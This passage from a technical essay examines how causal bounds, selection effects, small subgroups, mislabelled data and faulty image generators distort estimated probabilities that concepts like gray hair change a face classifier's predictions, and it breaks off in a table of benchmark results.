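Measuring other characteristics of the same people can help too. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from such measurements. Suppose that a fifth of the people in the original example have a gene for early graying. Of those with the gene, half are gray when young and 70% are gray when old. Among everyone else, nobody is gray when young and 20% are gray when old. The overall figures are still 10% and 30%.

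Among people with the gene, at most half can be gray only when old, because the other half are gray when young. Without the gene, exactly 20% are gray only when old. The overall share who are gray only when old is therefore at most 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, which lowers the upper bound from 0.333 to 0.26/0.90, or 0.289. The lower bound stays at 0.222.

In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) generalise this approach to incomplete graphs. They express each piece of causal knowledge as a constraint and look for the highest and lowest probabilities that satisfy all the constraints. The user must know that the additional variables are not effects of the cause, but need not know how they are related to one another. The method can also use separate data on each variable, which is useful when the measurements come from different studies.

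In simulations with six additional variables, Xie and Li's method reduced the average width of the range for the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency from 0.397 to 0.317. An older method that uses only the best single variable achieved most of this improvement, with a width of 0.325. Xie and Li can also include a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts, as age acts through gray hair. With one common cause and one mediator, the average width fell from 0.283 to 0.231, compared with 0.242 for the common cause alone.

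Mediators make the calculation much harder because the constraints are no longer linear. A solver may then stop at a local optimum and miss the true maximum or minimum. The reported range would then be too narrow and could exclude the right answer.

### Errors in the graph

An incomplete graph leaves a question unanswered, but a wrong graph can give an interval that excludes the true answer. Bjøru and colleagues describe the canonical interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability, but this holds only if the graph is correct and the noise variables are independent. Suppose the women who would go gray with age were the same ones who would need glasses, because of a common cause missing from the graph. The woman in the photograph would then have about a 0.074 chance of having at least one of the two, far below the interval of 0.121 to 0.138. This particular mistake would show up in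 the data, because gray hair and glasses would be correlated among old women.

The debatable arrow from Gender to Smiling is harder to check. It matters if we ask how the classifier would have labelled a woman if she had been a man, because under a model with this arrow, changing a person's gender can also change whether they smile. If gender and smiling are correlated only because of how the data were selected, part of the resulting effect is not due to gender.

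Bjøru and colleagues sensibly made age and gender independent, despite their correlation in the data. If the model had included an arrow from Gender to Young, supposing that a woman had been a man would also have changed some people's ages, and making young people old switches the label in 97% of cases. That mistake is easy to spot because everyone knows that gender does not determine age. Few people are as sure whether makeup affects the apparent shape of a nose, and someone who is unsure should report both the value 0.353 and the interval from 0.401 to 0.442.

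Reversing an arrow can change the answer even more. A correlation between gray hair and age is not enough to determine which causes the other. If the graph had an arrow from Gray Hair to Young, making people's hair gray would also make most of them old, and the answer would be far higher than 0.318.

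## How does the choice of samples distort the estimate?

The answer for a subgroup is an average over matched samples, so it depends on the photographs chosen as well as on the causal model. A poor set of photographs can bias the estimate, for example if there are only 15 of them or if some have the wrong concept label. Even a correct estimate can be misread as the answer to a different question. The 0.318 estimate for gray hair applies to people the classifier now labels young, not to everyone without gray hair.

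### Selecting people by their prediction

Suppose a classifier labels people "old" if they have at least two of gray hair, glasses and lined skin. Gray hair and glasses are concepts in the vocabulary, while lined skin is part of the remaining information w. Of 800 people without gray hair, half wear glasses. Half of those with glasses have lined skin, as do half of those without.

| Glasses | Lined skin | People | Prediction now | Prediction with gray hair |
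|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 200 | young | young |
| No | Yes | 200 | young | old |
| Yes | No | 200 | young | old |
| Yes | Yes | 200 | old | old |

The subgroup for the gray-hair question is the 600 people in the top three rows. No one in it who wears glasses has lined skin, but half of those without glasses do. Glasses and lined skin are independent among all 800 people but dependent within the subgroup, because the subgroup excludes people with both, whom the classifier already labels "old".

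A variable is a collider if two other variables both affect it. Selecting cases by the value of a collider usually makes its causes dependent. *Collider scope* (Munafò et al., 2017) gives the example of a bell that rings whenever either of two coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but if you hear the bell and see tails on one coin, the other must be heads. A classifier's prediction is a collider for all the concepts and other visible features that influence it.

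The calculation keeps each photograph's own w, so this dependence does not by itself bias the estimate. It would cause an error if the calculation instead paired the subgroup's concept values with a w drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the example, this would add lined skin to people with glasses, although no one in the subgroup has both.

The selection does limit whom the estimate describes. With gray hair, 400 of the 600 people in the subgroup would get the label "old", a probability of 0.667. Among all 800 people without gray hair, the figure is 600/800, or 0.75. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for this kind of gap. Let A be 1 for people who would get the label "old" with gray hair, and let S be 1 for people whom the classifier labels young now. Then

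(average of A in the subgroup) − (average of A among everyone) = Cov(A, S) ÷ P(S = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, S), is the average of A × S minus the product of the averages of A and S. In the example, the gap is (0.5 − 0.75 × 0.75)/0.75, or −0.083. The formula follows from algebra alone, without causal assumptions.

Pan and Pan apply it to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether the answer follows from the reasoning, researchers change one step and check whether the answer changes to match. Some include only the tasks that the model originally answered correctly. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, one model, GLM-5.3, passed this test 7.4 percentage points more often on the correctly answered tasks than on all of them. Both pass rates are accurate, but only the rate for all the tasks describes the model's reasoning in general.

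Pan and Pan recommend using every case whenever the response to the change can be measured for all of them. This is possible for a face classifier, since one can also generate gray-haired versions of people already labeled "old". But the estimate for everyone cannot replace the probability of sufficiency, so it is better to report both.

Selection can also create a difference between two subgroups. In the example, the probability is 1 for people with glasses and 0.5 for people without. But if we include people already labeled "old", gray hair would change the prediction for 200 of the 400 people in each subgroup. The probabilities differ only because the classifier labels fewer people with glasses as young.

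Bjøru and colleagues found a similar pattern. The probability for gray hair was 0.814 for men with glasses and 0.559 for men without. For women, it was 0.400 with glasses and 0.177 without. They suggest that the effect is stronger among people who wear glasses, though they mention the limited data. But the example shows that such a pattern can arise even if gray hair changes the prediction for equal shares of people with and without glasses. To check whether that happened here, one would need to know how many people in each group the classifier already labels old.

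### The mix of men and women

The overall figure for gray hair is a weighted average of the figures for men and women:

(519/1,505) × 0.580 + (986/1,505) × 0.181 = 0.318

With equal weights, it would be about 0.38. Both are correct averages for different mixtures of people.

The mixture of men and women in the subgroup depends on the classifier as well as on the photographs. If a retrained classifier labelled more men old, the subgroup would contain fewer men, and the overall figure could fall even if the figures for men and women stayed the same. A comparison of two classifiers should therefore give men and women the same weights for both.

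We can adjust the average to a target population by reweighting the photographs. Each photograph gets a weight equal to its group's share of the target divided by that group's share of the matched samples. If the target has equal numbers of men and women, each photograph of a man gets a weight of 0.5/0.345 = 1.45 and each photograph of a woman gets 0.5/0.655 = 0.76.

The shares have to describe the subgroup within the target population, and it is easy to use those of the whole population by mistake. Suppose a city has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 80% of the women have no gray hair and would be labeled "young". Men then make up 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of the city's subgroup, and the reweighted answer is 0.352 rather than 0.38.

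Reweighting by gender also assumes that the change affects predictions for men in CelebA as it would for men in the target population, and likewise for women. This is doubtful, because celebrities may have smoother skin and more flattering photographs than other people. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) recommend weighted estimates for comparing a model's performance across subgroups in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. But they warn that when the data are unrepresentative, such comparisons may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

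A large dataset does not remove the problem. Munafò and colleagues describe UK Biobank, a health study that invited about nine million people and recruited about 500,000. Only 11% of the participants smoke, compared with 19% of the general population. Another of their examples is a long-running study of families in the west of England. Among about 7,000 mothers in that study, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to whether they had a degree, but the two were associated among 791 mothers in a smaller study that included only families with DNA samples from several dates. Weights can correct such a distortion if researchers know which factors affected selection, but they often have no record of them.

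Reweighting fails if the dataset has no photographs of a group that the target contains. This is presumably why there is no figure for removing a five o'clock shadow from women. The figure for men is 0.000, so if women made up half of the target subgroup, the overall answer could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and no weights would narrow this range. A group can also be missing because the classifier never gives its members the original prediction. In that case, the group is not part of the subgroup, and its weight should be zero.

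### How precise are the figures for small subgroups?

Bjøru and colleagues report the size of each subgroup for the gray-hair question. Since each photograph's answer is 0 or 1, we can recover the number of predictions that changed and calculate confidence intervals:

| Subgroup | Photographs | Changed to "old" | Probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with glasses | 43 | 35 | 0.814 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
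| Men without glasses | 476 | 266 | 0.559 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Women with glasses | 15 | 6 | 0.400 | 0.20 to 0.64 |
| Women without glasses | 971 | 172 | 0.177 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| All men | 519 | 301 | 0.580 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| All women | 986 | 178 | 0.181 | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| Everyone | 1,505 | 479 | 0.318 | 0.30 to 0.34 |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual "estimate plus or minus a margin". For an observed share p among n photographs, the endpoints are

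[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The difference between men and women is far larger than chance would explain. The difference between men with and without glasses is also fairly clear, but the figure for women with glasses is too imprecise to be of much use.

The Wilson interval also gives a sensible range when no predictions change. If gray hair changed none of 30 predictions, the interval would run from 0 to 0.11. The attractiveness results include several probabilities of 0.000 but not the number of photographs, so we can't tell whether they rule out a probability of, say, 5%.

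Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula treats the photographs as independent. CelebA has 202,599 images of only 10,177 people, or about 20 per person (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022, *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*). The 15 photographs of women with glasses may therefore show fewer than 15 women.

Reweighting can increase the error that small subgroups add to the estimate. If the four combinations of gender and glasses had equal weights, each woman with glasses would count 65 times as much as each woman without. The overall estimate would be about 0.49 with a margin of error of 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the original average. Almost four fifths of the variance would come from the 15 women with glasses.

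For a concept with no downstream concepts, 384 randomly chosen photographs are enough for a margin of error of about 0.05. Bounds on probabilities of causation require much more data because they combine several proportions from experimental and observational data. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* that 1,921 experimental and 1,921 observational cases are enough for a margin of 0.05 on the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency. An earlier calculation required 6,147 of each. These are worst-case figures, and in their simulations the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 cases.

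The bounds on the probability of sufficiency can also magnify small errors, because their formulas divide by the subgroup's share of the population. If that share is 5%, an error of 0.01 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.20 in the bound. This problem doesn't arise if one can run the classifier on both versions of a photograph.

### Thousands of possible subgroups

A set of d yes-or-no concepts has 2^d complete combinations of values. If we can also leave concepts unspecified, as in "men, with or without glasses", it has 3^d possible subgroups. Ten concepts give 1,024 complete combinations and 59,049 subgroups. The nine concepts for the attractiveness classifier give 512 combinations, so the 2,000 test images average fewer than four per combination.

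Testing many subgroups produces false findings. Suppose someone compares 100 pairs of subgroups that do not really differ, and counts a difference as real if chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time. About five comparisons will seem to show a difference. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is above 99%.

Searching for the most affected subgroup also inflates its estimated probability. If the true probability is 0.30 in each of 100 separate subgroups of 15 people, there is a 78% chance that at least one estimate will be 0.60 or more. Small subgroups are the most likely to produce such extremes, so they tend to be at the top of any ranking.

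The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If predictions were as likely to change for women with glasses as for women without, six or more of 15 would change about 4% of the time. This is below 5% but above the 2.5% threshold for two comparisons. A difference as large as the one between men with and without glasses would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time, which is below the 0.25% threshold for 20 comparisons. We can also search for interesting subgroups in half of the photographs and estimate their probabilities from the other half.

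### Borrowing information from larger subgroups

One can also estimate the probability for a small subgroup from larger, similar ones. Among men, the probability for gray hair is 0.255 higher with glasses than without. Adding this difference to the 0.177 for women without glasses gives 0.43 for women with glasses, close to the observed 0.400. The calculation assumes that glasses make the same difference for women as for men. The 15 photographs are consistent with this assumption but are too few to test it.

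Several studies by Ang Li, Judea Pearl and their co-workers similarly train a neural network on subgroups with enough data, then use it to predict bounds on the joint probability of necessity and sufficiency for the others. In simulations, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilities of Causation from Finite Population Data*, learned the bounds for 32,768 subgroups from roughly 500 of them. Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, used about 2,000 subgroups and reached an average error of about 0.02.

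In *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a medical problem with ten yes-or-no characteristics, using 200,000 experimental records and 200,000 observational records. Of the 1,024 complete combinations of characteristics, 936 had fewer than 300 records, their minimum for a reliable estimate. They added subgroups that leave some characteristics unspecified, which are larger and so provide more reliable training examples.

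For one rare type of patient, the true bounds were 0.223 and 0.275. The network predicted 0.199 and 0.289, while the direct calculation gave 1 for both, which would have meant recommending a toxic drug with complete confidence. Across all the complete combinations, the network's average error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for the direct calculation.

These results depend on rare subgroups following the same patterns as common ones. They did in the simulations, where the same simple equations generated all the data. With real data, the true bounds are unknown, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is risky when looking for unfair treatment, because a classifier's predictions may be unusual for people who are rare in its training data. A predicted probability is a good reason to collect more photographs of a subgroup, but it is weak evidence about how the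 classifier treats it.

### Wrong concept labels

Mislabelled photographs can end up in the wrong subgroup. If a photograph of a gray-haired person has the label "not gray", it can enter the average for people without gray hair. This usually lowers the estimate because the person's hair is already gray.

Wu and colleagues checked several of CelebA's attributes by having two people examine samples of the images and agree on the correct values:

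| Attribute | Wrong among images labelled "yes" | Wrong among images labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Glasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |

At an error rate of 3.8%, about 57 of the 1,505 photographs would show gray-haired people. If none of their predictions changed, the probability for the people who really lack gray hair would be 479/1,448 = 0.331 instead of 0.318. If all of them changed, perhaps because the generator also altered something else, it would be 0.291. The actual number of gray-haired people is probably lower than 57, because the classifier is less likely to label them young.

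Label errors matter more for the opposite question, which is whether the classifier would have labelled people young without their gray hair when it labels them old with it. If 17% of that subgroup did not have gray hair, and removing it left their predictions unchanged, a true probability of 0.75 would be estimated as 0.62. The errors in the probabilities for adding and removing a concept can therefore be quite different.

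The errors also affect the causal model, because Bjøru and colleagues took the shares of gray-haired people from the same labels. For example, the range of 0.074 to 0.075 for a young woman's probability of going gray with age depends on the labels marking 0.1% of young women as gray-haired. If the true share were 1% and the share among old women stayed the same, the range would be 0.066 to 0.076.

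Some labels are unreliable because people disagree about what they mean. When two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images for Wu and colleagues, they disagreed about glasses in 3 images, gray hair in 37, youth in 169, arched eyebrows in 406 and pointy noses in 490. If they had labelled by tossing coins, they would have disagreed in about 500. CelebA also contains many duplicate pictures of the same face, and the original labels for a pointy nose contradict each other in 860 of 5,068 such pairs, so one copy of a face can be inside a subgroup and the other outside it.

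Someone could check the labels for glasses or gray hair by hand in a small subgroup, and the 58 photographs of people with glasses would take only a few minutes. This would not work for pointy noses, because two people sorting the same photographs would probably disagree about which men have one. The probability of 0.306 for giving young men a pointy nose covers only those who lack one, so it depends on that judgment.

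## How do generated counterfactual inputs distort the estimate?

Every answer for a single photograph depends on at least one generated image. If the generator adds lines around the eyes when it turns someone's hair gray, the lines may change the classifier's prediction, but the calculation treats that change as an effect of the hair color.

Averaging over a subgroup does not remove this kind of fault. If the added lines alone would switch the prediction for 5% of faces, the estimate could be as much as 0.05 too high. Using 150,000 photographs instead of 1,500 would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce this error.

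Random faults don't cancel out either. Because the classifier gives each image one of two labels, they make weak concepts seem stronger and strong ones weaker. Suppose random drawing faults give 5% of the generated images the wrong label, whichever label is right. A true probability of 0 would then be estimated as 0.05, and a true probability of 0.972 as 0.925.

### Known faults of the face generator

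Bjøru and colleagues use the whole original photograph as the remaining information w, so the generator has to overwrite the old concept values visible in it. The generator may leave traces of those values, because its training rewards images from which it can restore the original. If the classifier responds to these traces, the estimate will usually be too low. For example, the probability of 0.000 for removing makeup could mean that makeup does not matter to the age classifier or that some makeup remains in the generated image.

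Dividing age into two categories causes another error. When only the hair should change, the generator still receives the value Young = 1 and draws a typical young face, so a teenager may come out looking older and a 45-year-old younger. Bjøru and colleagues warn that this is especially harmful when the original prediction was wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a youthful 45-year-old "old", and we ask whether the label would change without his glasses. The generator removes the glasses but also makes his face look a few years younger. If the label switches to "young", the explanation will attribute the switch to the glasses, even though the younger face may have caused it.

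Bjøru and colleagues assume that this effect is negligible for the photographs they chose to explain, though they expect it to matter more generally. The assumption is less plausible for a subgroup of 1,505 photographs that were not chosen individually. Some of these people probably have the concept value Young = 0 although the classifier labels them young. Redrawing them as typical old people could change the label even if gray hair contributed nothing, which would make the estimate of 0.318 too high. Redrawing borderline young people as typical young people would make it too low.

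The same fault could inflate the figure of 0.972 for making young people old. Bjøru and colleagues do not report how often the classifier labels real old people "old". Suppose it does so for 80% of them, and labels 90% of real young people "young". Then at least 0.9 × 0.972 = 0.875 of all young people would get the label "old" when made old. If the generator drew old people as they appear in the photographs, that share would be about 0.80, leaving aside any adjustment for gender. The classifier would therefore label generated old faces "old" more often than real ones.

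The gray-haired images are also of poorer quality, which Bjøru and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in the data. Only 0.1% of the young women in CelebA and 0.4% of the young men have gray hair, so the generator had very few examples of the young, gray-haired faces it had to produce. It must have learned what gray hair looks like mainly from old people, and it may have learned some of their other features too.

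### Concepts outside the vocabulary

A generator can also change a concept outside the vocabulary. If Young were the only concept, Bjøru and colleagues would expect the generator to add gray hair whenever it made someone old. Including Gray Hair as a separate concept encourages the generator to change one without the other, because classifiers for both concepts score its images during training. But bags under the eyes are not among the five concepts for the age classifier, so no such classifier checks for them.

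Whether it is a mistake to add bags under the eyes depends on the question. Ageing causes them, so they belong in a picture of someone made older. Gray hair does not, so if they appear when only the hair should change, the estimate for gray hair also includes their effect.

This fault is harder to notice when the classifier and the generator learn from the same photographs, as they do in the CelebA study. Suppose the old people in a dataset mostly wear neckties and the young people do not. The classifier might rely on the tie, and the generator might add one whenever it makes a person look old. The probability for age would be high and the explanation would seem sensible, even though the classifier had responded only to neckties.

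Bjøru and colleagues argue that an expert can remove accidental correlations from the causal model, as they did for age and gender. This works for concepts in the graph, but the generator still learns to generate images from the original data. They recommend using a large vocabulary of concepts and warn against choosing concepts by what ought to guide the classifier, since that could hide unwanted behaviour. They chose the concepts that correlate most strongly with the label, which avoids this bias but could still miss a feature the classifier uses if it correlates only weakly with age. Another remedy would be to train the generator on photographs that do not contain the same accidental correlations.

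### Three tests of a generator

Nobody has a photograph of the same person at the same moment with gray hair and without it, so we can't compare a generated face with the correct one. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, instead test properties that any correct generator should have. Write G(x, z, z′) for the image that the generator makes from photograph x when the concept values change from z to z′. The properties are:

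- Composition: an edit that changes nothing returns the original, so G(x, z, z) = x.
- Reversibility: undoing an edit restores the original, so G(G(x, z, z′), z′, z) = x.
- Effectiveness: the new image shows the requested values z′.

The properties come from theorems about structural causal models. In 1998, Galles and Pearl proved that counterfactuals in every such model satisfy them, and Halpern proved that no further properties are needed. For images, Monteiro and colleagues measure the first two by the pixel distance between the original and returned images. They measure effectiveness with a separate classifier that judges whether the requested value is visible.

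One test is not enough to judge a counterfactual generator. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, Monteiro and colleagues included a generator that always returned the original image. It scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when asked to change the digit, it produced the right one only 10.5% of the time. Another model generated a new digit from the requested values without using the original image. It produced the right digit 97% of the time but did badly on the other two tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore treats a comparison of two generators as inconclusive unless one is clearly better on all three tests.

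Repeating an edit that requests no change can expose faults that are hard to see after a single edit. For one ordinary model, the distance from the original was 6.0 after one such edit and 17.4 after ten. The model that ignored the original had a distance of 19.0, so after ten edits the ordinary model's output kept almost nothing specific to the original digit.

The digit experiment also shows how correlations in the training data affect a generator. Monteiro and colleagues trained models on data in which each digit had its own typical colour, then used them to change the digit while keeping the colour. In some runs, they resampled the training data to make digit and colour independent. The results for one model are below, with colour error as a percentage of the full hue range.

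| Training data | Colour error without resampling | Colour error with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Colour unrelated to the digit | 1.3 | – |
| Colour tied to the digit | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Colour tied to the digit, except in 1% of images | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The 1% of exceptions helped a lot because they gave the model examples of unusual combinations. The exceptions alone helped a similar model less, leaving an error of 8.5, but resampling reduced it to 2.3. This suggests that rebalancing the CelebA photographs before training the generator might help. However, gray hair is ten times rarer among the young women than the exceptions were among the digits, and resampling can only repeat the few examples that exist.

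Monteiro and colleagues also found a trade-off between the tests on celebrity faces. Their model describes a face with 42 groups of hidden variables. When they inferred all 42 from the original photograph, the distance after an edit that left smiling unchanged was only 3.7, but the score for showing the requested expression was 0.85 out of 1. When they inferred only eight groups and let the model generate the rest, the expression score rose to 0.93 and the distance to 20.9. A generator that changes the smile more reliably may therefore also change more of the face.

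### What the tests can miss

The classifier used to measure effectiveness can itself be inaccurate. When Monteiro and colleagues trained these classifiers on digits whose colour was determined by the digit in all but 1% of cases, their accuracy at recognising digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so a biased classifier may still be good enough for choosing between generators, but it is less suitable for measuring how much error remains. For StarGAN, the generator in the CelebA study, the classifier should also be a new one, because StarGAN has already learned to produce images that the classifiers used in its training label as intended.

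A good reversibility score can even indicate a flaw in the generated images. Suppose a generator turns a woman's brown hair gray, and a second edit removes the gray. "Not gray" could mean brown, black or blond, and a truly gray-haired picture might not show the original color. If the generator always restores the brown hair, it has probably left some trace of it in the gray-haired image, and the classifier might respond to that trace. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a reversible process, which is hard to establish for real images.

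A generator that adds bags under the eyes together with gray hair could pass all three tests. An edit that requests no change would add no bags, undoing the gray-hair edit would remove them, and the judge for gray hair would detect gray hair. Detecting this fault would require checking concepts outside the vocabulary. CelebA has labels for 35 attributes besides the five in the age example, so one could train a classifier for each and see which classifiers' outputs change after an edit that should affect only the hair.

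The question about age needs images in which several concepts change together, such as an old face with gray hair and glasses. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing edits made one at a time with the same edits made all at once. If adding gray hair and then glasses gives a different face from adding both together, at least one of the two images is wrong.

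### Edits that exaggerate other attributes

Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, studied unintended changes in generated chest X-rays. They edited the patient's race, sex or disease. Their causal graph treats these attributes as independent, so changing one should not change the others. They applied classifiers trained on real X-rays to the generated ones and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with an attribute higher than a random image without it.

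The AUC for disease was 94.2% on real images and 97.8% on images edited to change the patient's sex. The increase was an artifact of the edit, which also made healthy patients look healthier and sick patients look sicker. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. Editing the disease similarly raised the AUC for race by 3.5 percentage points.

They traced the fault to a training step introduced in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023). That step adjusts the generator until a classifier recognises all the requested attributes as clearly as possible, including those that should stay the same. If the classifier gives a patient's mild disease a probability of 0.65, the adjustment pushes this probability towards 1 even when the edit changes only race. The remedy is to use 0.65 as the target for disease. With this correction, editing the patient's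 sex raised the AUC for disease by only 0.3 points, and editing the disease did not raise the AUC for race.

StarGAN's training also rewards clear yes-or-no values for every concept, so the same mechanism may explain why the CelebA generator turns faces of all ages into typical young or old ones. Xia and colleagues expect their correction to help other generators that learn from classifiers. With this correction, the training target for a 45-year-old's face would be the classifier's original uncertainty about age instead of a definite "young".

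Their results also show that a high effectiveness score can be misleading. After the original training step, a classifier recognised the edited sex with an AUC of 99.8%. But when they trained a new classifier only on these generated images and tested it on real ones, its AUC was 79.6%, compared with 99.6% for a classifier trained on real images. The edited X-rays contained signs of sex that were easy to recognise but did not match those in real X-rays. With the correction, the AUC on real images rose to 90.0%, still well below that of the classifier trained on real images.

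Diffusion models, newer generators that produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have a related problem. A setting called guidance strengthens the requested attributes at each step, but the usual version strengthens all of them together. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, in which adding a smile also made a person look older and gave them glasses.

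The proposed solution uses one guidance strength for the attributes that should change and another for the rest. In a test on 1,000 faces with strong guidance, adding or removing a smile by the usual method raised the AUC for smiling by 12.3 points and the AUC for gender by 3.0. With separate strengths, the AUC for smiling rose by 13.1 points and the AUC for gender fell by 1.5, so the edit still affected gender slightly, though less than before. The experiment is less informative about age, because the judge for age had an AUC of only 82.8% on real faces, compared with 99.2% for gender. It could easily miss a change in apparent age, which is the change that matters most when explaining an age classifier.

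### The unchanged edit as a baseline

Even when no change is requested, a generator's faults can alter an image enough to switch the classifier's prediction. The share of predictions that switch this way is a baseline for the reported probability. For explaining a classifier, this share is more useful than pixel distance, because a large change in the background may not affect the prediction, while a slight change around the eyes may switch it.

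In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 people without gray hair as young from their photographs. We generate two new versions of each photograph, one with the original concept values and one with gray hair.

| | "Young" with gray hair | "Old" with gray hair |
|---|---|---|
| "Young" after the unchanged edit | 670 | 270 |
| "Old" after the unchanged edit | 10 | 50 |

The usual estimate is 320/1,000 = 0.32. But the unchanged edit switches 60 predictions, so the baseline is 0.06, and subtracting it gives 0.26.

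The subtraction removes too much here if redrawing has no effect on the other 940 people. In that case, 270 of them would get the label "old" with gray hair. We don't know how many of the remaining 60 would, because redrawing alone already switches their label. The true probability is between 270/1,000 and 330/1,000, or 0.27 to 0.33. Subtraction gives 0.26, which is below this range because it removes all 60, as if gray hair would affect none of them, and also removes the 10 who went back to "young".

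We could instead leave out the 60 people, which gives 270/940 = 0.287. This amounts to comparing two generated images of each person instead of a generated image with a real one. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) similarly pairs reconstructed and counterfactual images to test whether a classifier is fair. But the 60 people were probably close to the boundary between "young" and "old", where gray hair would be more likely to change the prediction, so 0.287 may be slightly too low for the whole subgroup.

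These corrections don't account for errors that appear only when the hair changes. If 100 of the 270 predictions switched because the generator added wrinkles along with the gray hair, the baseline would still be 0.06. The baseline also misses changes that are too small to switch a label by themselves. Redrawing might age a face by a few years, which switches no labels until gray hair is added. Or it might make every face look younger, so that the baseline would be 0 and the estimate for gray hair would be too low. To detect such shifts, one can compare the classifier's scores, as well as its labels, before and after the unchanged edit. The unchanged edit should also use the same settings as the real one, since a diffusion model may copy a face well with weak guidance but distort it with strong guidance.

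Bjøru and colleagues made some of the images needed for a baseline but do not report one. Those images are the unchanged edits that replace the original photographs in the journal version.

For the age classifier, the near-zero figures for adding glasses and removing makeup are a partial substitute. Unless those edits also made people look younger, the baseline must be close to 0. A general shift towards younger faces could still make the estimate of 0.318 for gray hair too low.

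There is less evidence about the attractiveness classifier. Adding a five o'clock shadow to women switched 13.9% of predictions to "attractive", and some of these might have switched after any edit, for example because the generator smooths the skin. Several other edits switched none, but they include adding a big nose and removing a smile, which may lower the classifier's score for "attractive" and so cancel out the effect of smoother skin. Regenerating each photograph without changing any concept would separate the generator's effect from the concept's, and would take only one more image per photograph.

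## How close do estimated concept effects come to known ones?

Comparing a photograph with an unchanged copy shows only part of an estimate's error. To measure all of it, we need inputs whose true counterfactual versions we know. Researchers have made such inputs from sources including drawings of coloured bars, restaurant reviews and invented job applications. Most of their benchmarks measure how much a concept changes a classifier's score, rather than the probability that it changes the prediction.

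### Average and individual effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C as

E[f(x) under do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) under do(C = 0)]

where f(x) is the classifier's score for a class, usually between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all inputs. Medical researchers call the same quantity the average treatment effect when C is a treatment and f a health outcome.

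*CEBaB* also defines a concept's effect on a single input, which is the change in the score when the concept changes and the background circumstances stay the same. If x′ is the counterfactual version of x, this individual effect is f(x′) − f(x).

In the earlier imaginary set of 1,000 photographs, the classifier would label 620 people old if everyone had gray hair and 275 if no one did. With a score of 1 for "old" and 0 for "young", the average effect is 0.620 − 0.275 = 0.345. The probability of sufficiency differs, at 0.30, because it covers only the 400 people without gray hair whom the classifier labels young.

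Opposite changes also cancel out in an average effect. If gray hair switched 100 people from "young" to "old" and another 100 from "old" to "young", the average effect would be 0, even though gray hair would be sufficient for the label "old" in 100 cases.

With scores instead of labels, the two measures can differ even more. Suppose the classifier labels people old when their score is above 0.5. Raising everyone's score from 0.2 to 0.4 has an effect of 0.2 but changes no labels, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 has an effect of only 0.1 but changes every label.

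The individual effect is closer to what we need. If we calculate it from labels and average it over the subgroup alone, we get the probability of sufficiency. A method that estimates every individual effect correctly therefore also gives the correct probability for the subgroup.

### Pictures with known effects

Goyal and colleagues drew pictures of a single bar and trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. To confound it with the class, they made most horizontal bars red and most vertical bars green. They could measure the true effect by redrawing each bar in the other colour and running the classifier again.

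They did the same with photographs of bathrooms and showers, using an object pasted into the picture as the concept. They chose two kinds of room that are easy to confuse, because classifiers did not use the object when the rooms were easy to tell apart.

Their generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few hidden variables and rebuilds it from them. To make new pairs of images, they drew the hidden variables at random and generated two images that differed only in the concept. To edit a real image, they inferred its hidden variables, generated a version with the other concept value, and compared the classifier's scores for the real and generated images.

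The table also includes the plain difference in average score between images with and without the concept, and TCAV, which measures how often a tiny step towards the concept would raise the score. The percentages show what share of the horizontal and vertical bars were red, or what share of the bathrooms and showers contained the object.

| Pictures | Shares with the concept | True effect | New pairs | Edited originals | Plain difference | TCAV |
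|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
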